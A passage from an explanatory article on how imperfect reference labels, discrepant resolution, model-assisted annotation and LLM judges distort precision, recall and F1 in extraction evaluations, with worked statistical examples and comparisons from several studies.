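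Correcting those labels raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.73 to 0.83 and PaLM 2's from 0.71 to 0.81. It also raised GPT-4's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model's confidence separates consistent from inconsistent texts, from 0.81 to 0.93. The largest improvement Nahum and colleagues report, 15%, is a relative increase in the area under the curve.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found even higher error rates in two datasets for translating English sentences into logical formulas, where 42.5% and 42% of the labels had errors. Correcting the labels changed model scores by up to 23 points. Writing a logical formula is harder than copying a diagnosis, so these rates probably do not apply to most extraction datasets.

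*Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) describes a correction step for a dataset of relations between entities in academic articles. A procedure based on model predictions selected labels that might be wrong. A master's student then sorted the selected items into prediction errors, where the label was right, and annotation errors, where the prediction was right. The master's student and a doctoral student together decided the final labels for the annotation errors.

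### The trouble with checking only disagreements

Nahum and colleagues and the relation-extraction project both looked for label errors where a model disagreed with the label. This saves experts a lot of time. But when the model and the original annotator make the same mistake, nobody reviews the item, and the mistake stays in the corrected reference as a correct answer.

In diagnostic medicine, this design is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one, and uses a third, better test only on the patients for whom the first two disagree. The FDA advises against using the corrected results to measure the new test's performance, and its guidance includes an example with 220 patients.

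The new test and the older one are both positive for 40 patients and both negative for 171, and they disagree on the other nine. A perfect third test shows that the new test was right about eight of the nine. If the laboratory corrects the older test's results for those eight patients, the two tests agree on 219 patients instead of 211, and agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%.

The guidance also gives the true status of all 220 patients. Among the 211 on whom the tests agreed, both were wrong about seven: one healthy patient whom both called sick, and six sick patients whom both missed. The new test was actually right about 212 patients, or 96.4%. In terms of precision, recall and F1, its scores are:

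| Reference for the new test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 40/45 (0.89) | 40/44 (0.91) | 0.90 |
| Older test after correcting disagreements | 45/45 (1.00) | 45/46 (0.98) | 0.99 |
| True status of every patient | 44/45 (0.98) | 44/51 (0.86) | 0.92 |

Recall is distorted most, because the corrected reference still omits the six sick patients whom both tests missed. The equivalent in extraction would be diagnoses that neither the annotator nor the system listed.

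This procedure can raise agreement but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the tests already agree. The FDA points out that even replacing the third test with a coin flip would improve the result. With nine disagreements, the coin would favour the new test in four or five on average, raising agreement to about 98%.

However, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) show in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that although correcting disagreements always raises the apparent scores, either the corrected or the original score may be closer to the truth. In their invented data, a new test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 90% against the older test, while its true value is estimated at 95.6%. By their figures, correcting every disagreement would give 98.6%, which is three points too high, whereas the uncorrected figure is almost six points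 too low.

The same reasoning applies to the result of Nahum and colleagues. The combined models agreed with the original label on 458 of 640 examples, or 72%. Adding the 84 disputes that the experts decided in the models' favour raises this to 542, or 85%. If 5% of the 458 unchecked labels were wrong, the true accuracy would be about 81%. It would fall to 72% only if 84 of them (18%) were wrong. If the experts judged the disputes correctly, the models were probably better than the original labels suggested, but by less than the corrected scores imply. The label error rates of 6–21%, by contrast, are minimums for the sampled examples, because they leave out every mistake that the models shared.

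Such corrections also favour some systems over others. Each changed label moved the reference towards the combined answer of GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, so models that answer like these four tend to score higher. DeBERTa, a smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on other examples from the same datasets, dropped from an F1 of 0.76 to 0.73 and from second to eighth place among nine models. It may have learned the mistakes in the original labels, which would justify the drop. But if DeBERTa was right about an example that both the original annotator and the four models got wrong, it got no credit, because the experts never saw that example.

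The remedy is to have experts also recheck a random sample of the items on which the system and the reference agree. For extraction, that includes passages where neither extracted anything. Without this sample, the uncorrected score should stay the main result. For example, in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, the laboratory retested disputed specimens and described the results but did not use them to reclassify disagreements in the primary analysis. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, by contrast, reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after extra tests on disputed specimens.

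### Labels made with a model's help

Annotators who see a model's answers before they decide can also bring shared errors into the reference. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showing annotators such suggestions raised Llama's F1 by 35 points. The preregistered experiment also tested GPT-4 and several ways of presenting the suggestions, with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five workers labelled each quote using a fixed list of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Employers", and a label entered the reference if at least three of them chose it. One group of workers saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. Another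 group saw a plain list of labels from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Labels under test | Reference | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Workers without suggestions | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | Workers who saw GPT-4's list | 0.79 |
| Llama | Workers without suggestions | 0.44 |
| Llama | Workers who saw Llama's list | 0.79 |
| Llama | GPT-4 | 0.62 |

The workers accepted most of GPT-4's suggestions. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. The effect was much larger than average for some labels. GPT-4's F1 on a label about trust in community organisations rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The label "Basing decisions on data" applied to four quotes in the unassisted reference and 19 in the assisted one, so a social scientist would have drawn a different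 conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

The usual warning signs of poor annotation did not appear. Workers with suggestions failed simple comprehension questions about as often as workers without them, and they reported more confidence in their answers. They also spent longer on each quote, 66–91 seconds compared with 54, though they had to rate the suggestions as well. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% without help to 38% when the screen had already highlighted the labels. Agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions, so it was not the sign of a reliable reference that evaluators normally take it to be.

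The last row of the table uses GPT-4 as an independent annotator, with no human involvement. Scored against GPT-4's labels, Llama would have an F1 of 0.62, 18 points higher than against the unassisted workers' labels. The two models may interpret the labels similarly to each other but differently from the workers. The workers' labels may also be noisy, since agreement between workers was low to medium in a preliminary test.

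For the same reason, the increase to 0.79 may partly reflect a more accurate reference, since some suggestions may have reminded workers of correct labels they would otherwise have overlooked. The experiment has no expert reference to separate this effect from copying. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels that workers made with Llama's list could help distinguish the two. If suggestions mainly help workers find the right answer, both models should gain from either list, but if workers mainly copy, the model that wrote the list should gain most.

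The size of the effect may not carry over to clinical extraction. The participants were crowd workers without special knowledge of the subject, and according to the paper, domain experts may be less easily swayed. The task was also subjective, and workers chose from a fixed list of labels, so they saw every possible answer, including those the model had not suggested. A doctor reviewing a list of extracted diagnoses, like a verifier, sees only what the system found and so could miss its omissions, which would make the system's recall look better than it is.

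## What happens when the same output is scored against both?

To measure the effect of the reference, evaluators have to score the same output twice, once against a judge model and once against people. Few studies do this, and their results disagree on which reference gives higher scores. In two comparisons described earlier, on contract fields and on quotes about health decisions, a model-based reference gave scores 13 and 18 points higher than a human one. In other studies the judge-based score was up to 35 points lower, and several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

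Suppose a judge and an expert check the same 100 extracted items. The judge accepts seven that the expert rejects, and the expert accepts three that the judge rejects. They agree on 90 items, and precision is 4 points higher with the judge:

difference in precision = (items only the judge accepts − items only the expert accepts) / all items.

If the judge and the expert agree on 90% of items, their scores can differ by at most 10 points, but the agreement rate doesn't show the size or direction of the difference. If they were equally strict, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With 100 items, the ten disagreements would split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so a 4-point difference would be weak evidence that the judge is more lenient. All ten would go the same way in only one of 512 samples on average. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard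 method for paired yes-or-no decisions.

### Substance use disorders in veterans' notes

Mahbub and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to search 919,783 notes on 178,467 US veterans who had visits related to substance use in January 2023. The model looked for diagnoses in 11 categories, such as alcohol, opioids and amphetamines, and returned text in 622,551 of about 10.1 million attempts. The researchers then removed the 14.59% of extractions that broke simple phrase rules or did not resemble any passage in the note.

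In 80,006 notes, Llama extracted a disorder for which the hospital had recorded no matching diagnosis code. A larger open model, gpt-oss-20b, judged these extractions and corrected the ones it rejected. With these judgments and corrections as the reference, Llama's relaxed F1 was 0.796 and its strict F1 was 0.774.

These scores cover a difficult subset, less than 9% of the notes. The subset excludes extractions that a code supported, which are more likely to be correct. It also excludes cases in which Llama returned nothing, so missed diagnoses do not lower the scores. Llama had earlier reached a relaxed F1 of 0.90 against expert labels on 923 other notes. The drop from 0.90 to 0.80 is not evidence about the judge, because the researchers had used those 923 notes to choose the prompt and had not selected them for conflicts with the codes.

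For a direct comparison, a clinical psychologist reviewed 100 randomly chosen notes from the difficult subset. Llama's output on those notes received these scores:

| Measure | Judge as reference | Expert as reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed precision | 0.8179 | 0.7828 | 0.0351 |
| Relaxed recall | 0.8244 | 0.7837 | 0.0407 |
| Relaxed F1 | 0.8192 | 0.7825 | 0.0367 |
| Strict F1 | 0.80 | 0.7750 | 0.025 |

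All four scores are higher with the judge, but they come from the same extractions, so they are not independent evidence. The study gives no confidence intervals, but its agreement figures allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The judge and the expert agreed on 87.67% of the extractions that had no matching code. Each of the 100 notes contained at least one such extraction, so the smallest total that fits this percentage is 146, with 18 disagreements. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a difference of 4 points or more would arise about one time in four. The comparison therefore does not establish that the judge was more lenient than the expert.

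Mahbub and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the expert's "more conservative and comprehensive clinical interpretation". Their error analysis does not fit the claim that the expert was more conservative. Most disagreements concerned stimulants, and the judge often missed details elsewhere in the note that identified the drug. In some cases it did not count "stimulant" or "other stimulant" as evidence of an amphetamine use disorder. Rejecting extractions that the expert accepts lowers the judge-based score, so it does not explain why the expert-based score was lower.

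This strictness probably affected the results for amphetamines in the larger set. Llama's relaxed F1 against the judge was 0.61 for amphetamines and 0.87 for alcohol, and in the sample of 100 notes the judge and the expert agreed least often about amphetamines (83%). Some of Llama's apparent errors on amphetamines may be the judge's mistakes, so the judge-based score for amphetamines could be too low even if the overall score is too high.

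Other disagreements must have lowered the expert-based score. The judge also confused "other stimulant use disorder" with "other or unknown substance use disorder". If Llama classified a stimulant diagnosis as "other or unknown", the judge could accept it while the expert rejected it.

The word "comprehensive" suggests another explanation. The expert also reviewed categories for which Llama had returned nothing. The judge and the expert agreed on 92% of decisions across all 11 categories, and the percentages for the separate categories imply 83 disagreements in 1,100 decisions. If 18 of these concerned extractions without a code, about 65 concerned empty categories or diagnoses that did have a code. The expert may have found diagnoses in the empty categories that Llama had missed. If the scores for the 100 notes count such omissions, they would be lower against the expert even if the expert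 was no stricter about Llama's extractions. The direction of the disagreements would show which explanation is right, but Mahbub and colleagues do not report it.

The overall agreement of 92% is also less informative than the 87.67%, because most notes mention only a few substances and it is easy to agree that the other categories are empty. Both figures may be somewhat high because the expert saw Llama's answer before deciding whether the note supported it, and also assessed the judge's reasoning. An expert who listed the diagnoses from the note alone might have disagreed more with both models.

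A second expert might also have disagreed with the first. In the cohort study by Sturm and colleagues, replacing one human rater with another changed GPT-4o's F1 by 17 points, more than four times the difference between judge and expert in the substance use study. That study had only one expert, so its results cannot show whether the judge differed from that expert more than another psychologist would have.

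Mahbub and colleagues also tested the extractions without labels. If the extracted diagnoses are real, they should help predict which patients later receive specialist care for substance use. About 29% of the patients received such care between February and April 2023. A simple statistical model based on the extractions predicted which patients would receive it with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the diagnosis codes and 0.84 for both together.

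The test also covered 7,014 patients whose notes, but not codes, indicated an alcohol use disorder. Of these, 32.19% later received specialist care, slightly more than the 30.83% among patients whose notes and codes agreed. This is good evidence that many of the uncoded extractions are clinically meaningful. However, the prediction model received the extracted wording, which can include a disorder's severity, but only a yes or no for each group of codes, so the comparison favoured the extractions. A phrase such as "heavy drinker" may also predict treatment without being a diagnosis. The AUC therefore cannot show whether 0.82 or 0.78 is closer to the true F1.

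### Relations in cancer immunotherapy abstracts

Xie, Fang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. Immune checkpoints are molecules that restrain the immune system, and some cancer drugs work by blocking them. Four LLMs extracted 140,462 triples from 9,978 abstracts on the subject. Each triple consists of two entities and the relation between them, such as a drug inhibiting a protein.

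Two experts checked a sample of 51 triples, and DeepSeek-V3 checked the same triples as a verifier. The table compares the judge with the experts' final labels:

| | Experts accepted | Experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 30 | 0 |
| Judge rejected | 18 | 3 |

Precision is 48/51 (0.94) according to the experts and 30/51 (0.59) according to the judge. If the experts and the judge were equally strict, all 18 of their disagreements would fall on the same side only about once in 130,000 samples. The 35-point difference is therefore too large to be chance, even with only 51 triples, but its exact size is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 22 to 48 points. Unlike the expert in the substance use study, these experts did not see the judge's verdicts.

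The sample contains too few wrong triples to show whether the judge also accepts mistakes. The judge rejected all three, but one that accepted half of all wrong triples would still do so one time in eight. Even if it had accepted all three, the judge-based precision would have been at most 6 points above the experts' figure. Xie and colleagues describe the judge's figure as a lower bound on precision for this sample, but it may not be one for an extraction system that makes more mistakes.

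The judge was also one of the four extraction models. It showed no sign of favouring its own triples, since it gave Qwen's the highest precision, but each model had only 12 or 13 triples in the sample. The experts later labelled 100 more. If a new triple counted as correct only when both experts accepted it, 13 of the 151 triples were wrong, giving a precision of 0.914. Xie and colleagues did not run the judge on the new triples, so only the original 51 allow a paired comparison.

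The experts' labels depended heavily on their instructions. At first they agreed on only 55% of the 51 triples, because one was consistently stricter. When they scored the triples again using a written rubric, agreement rose to 92%. They still disagreed on four triples, but precision is 48/51 under either expert's labels. With the same rubric, they agreed on 94% of the 100 new triples.

Before they had the rubric, the two experts disagreed on about 23 triples, more than the 18 on which the judge differed from their final labels. If the stricter expert had scored alone without a rubric, precision might have been much closer to the judge's figure. The rubric made the experts consistent with each other, but the judge received the same rubric and still rejected more than a third of the triples they accepted.

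### Other paired comparisons

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) also found the judge stricter than human raters when both compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and the raters accepted 72.0%. The raters accepted 10.8% that the judge rejected, and the judge accepted 0.9% that the raters rejected. Since 0.9% is at least one answer, 10.8% is about twelve or more, and a 12–1 split is very unlikely to be chance. The judge tended to reject correct answers that weren't specific enough, while the raters accepted them.

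Precision and recall can differ in opposite directions. *GRID* (2026) describes a system that extracts relations from articles about cyberattacks, and three people reviewed a sample of its judge's decisions. For precision, the judge assessed 191 extracted relations. For recall, it decided whether the output contained each of 187 relations from a reference. The published percentages imply these counts:

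| | Judge | Reviewers | Only the judge accepted | Only the reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 105/191 (0.550) | 116/191 (0.607) | 13 | 24 |
| Recall | 42/187 (0.225) | 40/187 (0.214) | 9 | 7 |

Either difference could be due to chance, although a split as uneven as 24–13 would occur by chance only about one time in ten. The two differences almost cancel out in F1, which is 0.319 with the judge and 0.316 with the reviewers. The sample mixes outputs from several extraction methods, so these F1 scores do not describe any one system, but they show that precision can differ even when F1 scores are similar. The reviewers recorded whether they agreed with the judge's verdict, so they may have differed from it less than if they had worked independently.

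Judge and human scores were almost identical in a study of climate research. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and three annotators check 1,000 triples. The judge agreed with the majority of the annotators on 97.7%, so their precision figures for this sample can differ by at most 2.3 points. After filters removed doubtful triples, the judge accepted 98.96% of the remaining 23,327. The annotators accepted 625 of the 631 triples in their sample that passed the same filters, or 99.0%.

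Both the judge and the extraction system used Gemini models, yet the scores were not visibly inflated. This may be because the judge only had to decide whether the short passage given as evidence for each triple supported it. The judge for the veterans' notes, by contrast, had to read a whole note and separate current diagnoses from old or copied text.

In some studies, the choice of judge model matters as much as the choice between a judge model and experts. *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two judge models to check 83,438 relations extracted from medical abstracts. GPT-4.1 rated 85.44% of them valid and DeepSeek-V3 88.10%, while two experts each rated more than 86% valid in a smaller sample. Because the judge models differed by 2.7 points and the sample sizes differed, the results do not show whether judge models are stricter or more lenient than experts.

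How a study counts uncertain items can also change the result. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), an LLM wrote down facts from memory, and two of the paper's authors rated 94.5% and 90% of a sample true. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web for evidence on a pared-down version of the task, rated only 76.2% and 83.9% true. But they rated just 1.7% and 1.4% false, similar to the authors' 2% and 1%, and called most of the rest "plausible". The judges therefore look much stricter than the people if "plausible" counts as wrong, but most of that difference disappears if it counts as correct.

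In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025), older judge models had trouble even counting the correct relations in the output of models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The best judge, GPT-4o mini, matched the human counts in less than 60% of cases on every dataset. Exact matching is a demanding test, because a count that is off by one fails just like one that is off by ten. The researchers suspected that the loosely formatted output partly caused the mismatches.

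A judge model that inflates a weaker system's scores more than a stronger one's will understate the difference between them. This happened in *TogoMCP* (Kinjo, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 20 questions about life-science databases, once from memory and once with access to the databases. A judge, Claude Opus 4.7, and three experts scored the answers from 4 to 20. The judge scored both sets higher than the experts did, but the difference was larger for the answers from memory. Database access therefore raised scores by 5.12 points according to the experts but only 3.48 according to the judge.

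This difference of 1.64 points is larger than chance variation between questions would explain. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard deviations and correlation, is about 0.4 to 2.8 points. But the difference is no larger than the variation between experts, whose individual scores gave gains of 6.55, 5.70 and 3.10. On scales from 1 to 5, the judge's scores showed a larger gain than the experts' in recall (2.39 against 1.80) but a smaller one in precision (1.00 against 1.63).

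The next table lists the comparisons that have scores from both a judge model and people. A positive difference means the judge model's score was higher.

| Study | Task and measure | Judge's job | Judge | People | Difference | Beyond sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahbub and colleagues | Substance use diagnoses, relaxed F1 | Corrector | 0.819 | 0.783 | +0.037 | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Immunotherapy relations, precision | Verifier | 0.588 | 0.941 | −0.353 | Yes |
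| *GRID* | Cyberattack relations, precision | Verifier | 0.550 | 0.607 | −0.058 | No |
| *GRID* | Cyberattack relations, recall | Matcher | 0.225 | 0.214 | +0.011 | No |
| Acharya and colleagues | Climate relations, precision | Verifier | 0.990 | 0.990 | About 0 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Medical relations, precision | Verifier | 0.854 and 0.881 | Over 0.86 | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Legal answers, share correct | Matcher | 0.621 | 0.720 | −0.099 | Yes |
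| Kinjo and colleagues | Answers from memory, 4–20 points | Rater | 14.89 | 11.28 | +3.61 | Yes |
| Kinjo and colleagues | Answers with databases, 4–20 points | Rater | 18.37 | 16.40 | +1.97 | Yes |

Among the extraction studies here, only the one on immunotherapy found a difference clearly beyond sampling error, and its judge was too strict. We cannot tell from the table how often judges are too strict or too lenient, because it includes few studies and they differ in their models, tasks and instructions. A "No" in the last column does not mean that the judge and the people were equally strict. For example, the sample of 100 veterans' notes could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

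### Replacing a panel of clinicians

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* shows that a single judge can be too lenient on one criterion and too strict on another. The audit compared six open models with clinical experts at a German university hospital on summaries and patient letters, not extraction. Depending on the dataset, the judges rated a text on several criteria, chose the better of two texts, or looked for errors.

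In a case study, the researchers replaced the expert panel with one of the judges that had matched it well on each type of task, and counted how many decisions changed:

- For ratings, the judge chose a different category from the panel in 57.2% of cases (95% interval 48.5–64.8%).
- For choices between two texts, it named a different winner in 41.7% of cases (26.9–58.4%).
- For error detection, it missed 10% of the errors that experts considered major or critical (5–18%).

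Most of the rating changes were systematic. On scales from 1 to 5, gpt-oss-120b rated the accuracy of report summaries 0.66 points higher than the experts did, and their thoroughness 0.48 points lower. For summaries of nursing notes, it rated accuracy 0.56 points higher and thoroughness 1.05 points lower. The intervals for all four differences exclude zero. Accuracy and thoroughness are loosely comparable to precision and recall, so a judge with the same tendencies might overstate an extraction system's precision and understate its recall, though the audit did not test this.

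The direction of the judge's error sometimes changed between datasets. The same judge rated the usefulness of report summaries 0.54 points too high and that of nursing summaries 0.21 points too low. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist scored answers to patients' questions lower for completeness than the judge did, whereas the judge in the audit underrated thoroughness. The ophthalmologist was also stricter than a junior colleague on every criterion, so a judge's apparent bias depends partly on which doctor it is compared with. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians and similar overall results for questions about surgery.

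High agreement statistics did not rule out these shifts. On report summaries, the judges' chance-corrected agreement with the experts reached 0.87, which is usually described as almost perfect. But this statistic counts near misses as partial agreement, so a judge that often rates texts one point too high can still score well on it. The same errors count in full toward the average rating, which people use to compare systems.

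Replacing the expert panel with a judge model also increased the share of comparisons won by LLM-written text. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the LLM-written one in 7.4%, with ties in the rest. The judge preferred the human-written summary in 66.3% and the LLM-written one in 33.7%. All six models tested as judges chose LLM-written text more often than the experts did. One of them, a Qwen model, had written the LLM summaries, but other judges favoured those summaries even more strongly, so a model recognising its own writing cannot be the main cause.

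Judges varied widely in the share of clinically harmful errors they found, from 13% for medgemma-27b, a model adapted to medicine, to 90% for the Qwen model in the case study. The Qwen model reached 90% partly by raising many false alarms. If such a judge were used to verify extracted items, it would accept few wrong items but reject many correct ones, so measured precision would probably be too low.

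Longer instructions did not reliably help. In the rating tasks, adding detailed rules for each criterion moved all the models further from the experts' scores, while adding examples of rated texts moved most of them closer. For error detection, similar rules improved four of the models but made medgemma-27b worse. A rubric that makes human experts agree, as in the immunotherapy study, therefore needs to be tested with the judge model that will use it.

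## Why does an imperfect reference raise some scores and lower others?

A reference can omit a true item or include a false one. Either mistake can raise or lower a system's score, depending on whether the system made the same mistake.

Suppose a set of documents contains 200 true items. A system extracts 200 items, of which 160 are true and 40 are false, so its true precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. Any mistake in the reference then has one of four effects:

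| | Mistake in the reference | What the system did | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Omits a true item | Extracted it | Falls | Falls |
| b | Omits a true item | Missed it too | No change | Rises |
| c | Includes a false item | Extracted it too | Rises | Rises |
| d | Includes a false item | Left it out | No change | Falls |

A system's scores rise or stay the same when it makes the same mistake as the reference, and fall or stay the same when it is right and the reference is wrong. The apparent score therefore depends on how many mistakes of each type the reference contains.

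### Mistakes that are independent of the system's

The simplest assumption is that the reference treats items the system extracted no differently from items it left out. Write p for the system's true precision, r for the share of true items that the reference includes, and g for the share of false items that it includes. A share p of the extracted items is true, and the reference includes a share r of those. The remaining 1 − p are false, and the reference includes a share g of those. Adding the two gives

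apparent precision = p·r + (1 − p)·g.

Recall starts from the items in the reference. Write t for the share of those items that are true, q for the system's true recall, and f for the share of all possible false items that the system extracts. Then

apparent recall = t·q + (1 − t)·f.

If the reference only omits items, g is 0 and t is 1. Precision falls to p·r, but recall stays at q. For example, a human annotator who misses 10% of the true items at random will list 180 of the 200. On average, the 20 omissions include 16 items the system found and 4 it missed. Precision is 144/200, or 0.72, and recall is 144/180, still 0.80. F1 drops to 0.76.

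If the reference only adds false items, r is 1. Precision rises to p + (1 − p)·g, and recall falls because any useful system extracts a smaller share of the false items than of the true ones. Suppose there are 1,000 possible false items and the reference includes 20 of them at random. On average, fewer than one of the 20 will be among the system's 40 false extractions. Precision barely changes, from 0.800 to 0.804, while recall drops from 0.80 to 0.73. Free text has more possible false items, so chance matches are even rarer.

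Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derive the same result for medical tests in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. If the test's mistakes are independent of the reference's, a useful test's apparent sensitivity (its recall) is always too low, unless the reference has no false positives.

Precision can go either way when the reference makes both kinds of mistake. Setting apparent precision equal to p gives the point where the two effects cancel:

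p = g / (g + 1 − r).

Foody gives this formula in different notation. Measured precision is too high for systems whose true precision is below the value at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel, and too low for systems above it. For a lenient judge that accepts 95% of correct items and 75% of wrong ones, that value is 0.94, so this judge would overstate the precision of most systems. A system with a true precision of 0.80 would score 0.91.

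### Shared errors

If the system and the reference tend to make the same mistakes, they match more often than the formulas above predict. A covariance measures this. For true items, it is the share that both the system and the reference include, minus the share expected under independence, q·r. For false items, it is the share that both include minus f·g. Together they give the number of extra matches:

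extra matches = true items × covariance for true items + possible false items × covariance for false items.

Apparent precision and recall are then

- precision = (expected matches + extra matches) / extracted items
- recall = (expected matches + extra matches) / items in the reference

Subtil and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for recall. A positive covariance adds matches without changing the length of either list, so it raises precision, recall and F1 above what independent mistakes would give, and a negative covariance lowers them.

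The next table compares the system with four references. The lenient judge omits 20 of the 40 items the system missed and accepts 20 of the system's 40 false extractions. The strict judge rejects 40 correct extractions but lists all 40 items the system missed.

| Reference | Items | Mistakes | Expected matches | Actual matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 160 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
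| Human, misses 10% at random | 180 | 20 | 144 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Lenient judge | 200 | 40 | 144 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Strict judge | 160 | 40 | 128 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Both judges make 40 mistakes, but the system's F1 differs by 23 points between them. The lenient judge makes only mistakes that the system also made. If its 40 mistakes had been independent of the system's, precision, recall and F1 would all have been about 0.72 instead of 0.90.

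The letters in the first table give exact conditions. Precision is too high when c is greater than a, meaning that the reference accepts more of the system's false items than it rejects of its correct ones. F1 is too high when

(2 − F)·(c − a) + F·(b − d) > 0,

where F is the true F1. At an F of 0.80 the two weights are 1.2 and 0.8, so accepting one of the system's false items affects the comparison one and a half times as much as omitting an item that the system also missed.

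Shared errors can also cancel out the effect of independent ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which 20% of patients have typhoid. A new test detects 80% of the sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. It is scored against two references. Blood culture detects half of the sick patients and never flags a healthy one. A hypothetical second reference correctly classifies 85% of the sick and 85% of the healthy. The recall figures below are published, and precision and F1 are calculated from the same assumptions.

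| Reference | Correlation with the new test's errors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | – | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Blood culture | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Blood culture | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Hypothetical test | 0 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hypothetical test | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Hypothetical test | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

One score can be accurate when the others are not. With a correlation of 0.4, the hypothetical test gives the correct F1, but precision is 14 points too high and recall is 13 points too low. At 0.7, recall is almost correct, but precision is 28 points too high. For blood culture at 0.4, recall is too high and precision is too low.

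The dependence is strongest when the output under test helps to determine the reference. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this incorporation bias and say it inflates both sensitivity and specificity. In one of their examples, researchers tested how well scans detect a faulty brain shunt, using as the reference the decision to operate, which surgeons made after seeing the scans. A judge model that sees the extracted items before it writes the reference creates a similar dependence.

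### When true items are rare

The same error rate in the reference distorts scores more when there is little to extract. If 100 of 1,000 notes contain a certain diagnosis, a reference that wrongly adds it to 10% of the other notes gains 90 false items, almost as many as the 100 true ones.

Foody's simulations show how much it matters whether the classifier and the reference make the same mistakes. They use a classifier that flags 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 20% of negative ones, and a reference that mislabels 10% of each group. In one version, the reference's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. In the other, the classifier makes every mistake the reference makes, plus some of its own. The table shows the results when 10% of cases are positive, and figures for 30% calculated in the same way.

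| Positive cases | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Perfect | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 10% | Independent mistakes | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10% | Shared mistakes | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 30% | Perfect | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 30% | Independent mistakes | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 30% | Shared mistakes | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

When 10% of cases are positive, half of the cases that the reference labels positive are actually negative. Independent mistakes then lower recall by 30 points, compared with 12 points when 30% of cases are positive. Shared mistakes more than double precision when 10% are positive. Foody's 10% is realistic for clinical extraction, since only about a tenth of the veterans' notes described earlier contained a diagnosis in a given category.

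Foody concludes that independent mistakes lower all four basic accuracy measures, including precision. In the simulation, however, precision rises slightly when positives are rare. The formula for the point where the effects cancel predicts this. With this reference the point is 0.50, and the classifier's true precision is below it in the rarer case (0.31) and above it in the other (0.63).

Shared mistakes can even make a useless classifier look good. Foody also simulated a classifier that guesses at random and a reference that mislabels 30% of cases, all of which the classifier gets wrong too. If half the cases are positive, the same arithmetic gives an apparent F1 of 0.80, although the true F1 is 0.50.

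### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Foody's version with fully shared mistakes is an extreme case, but language models do share many errors. Besides the 71 models described earlier, Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on a second set of multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

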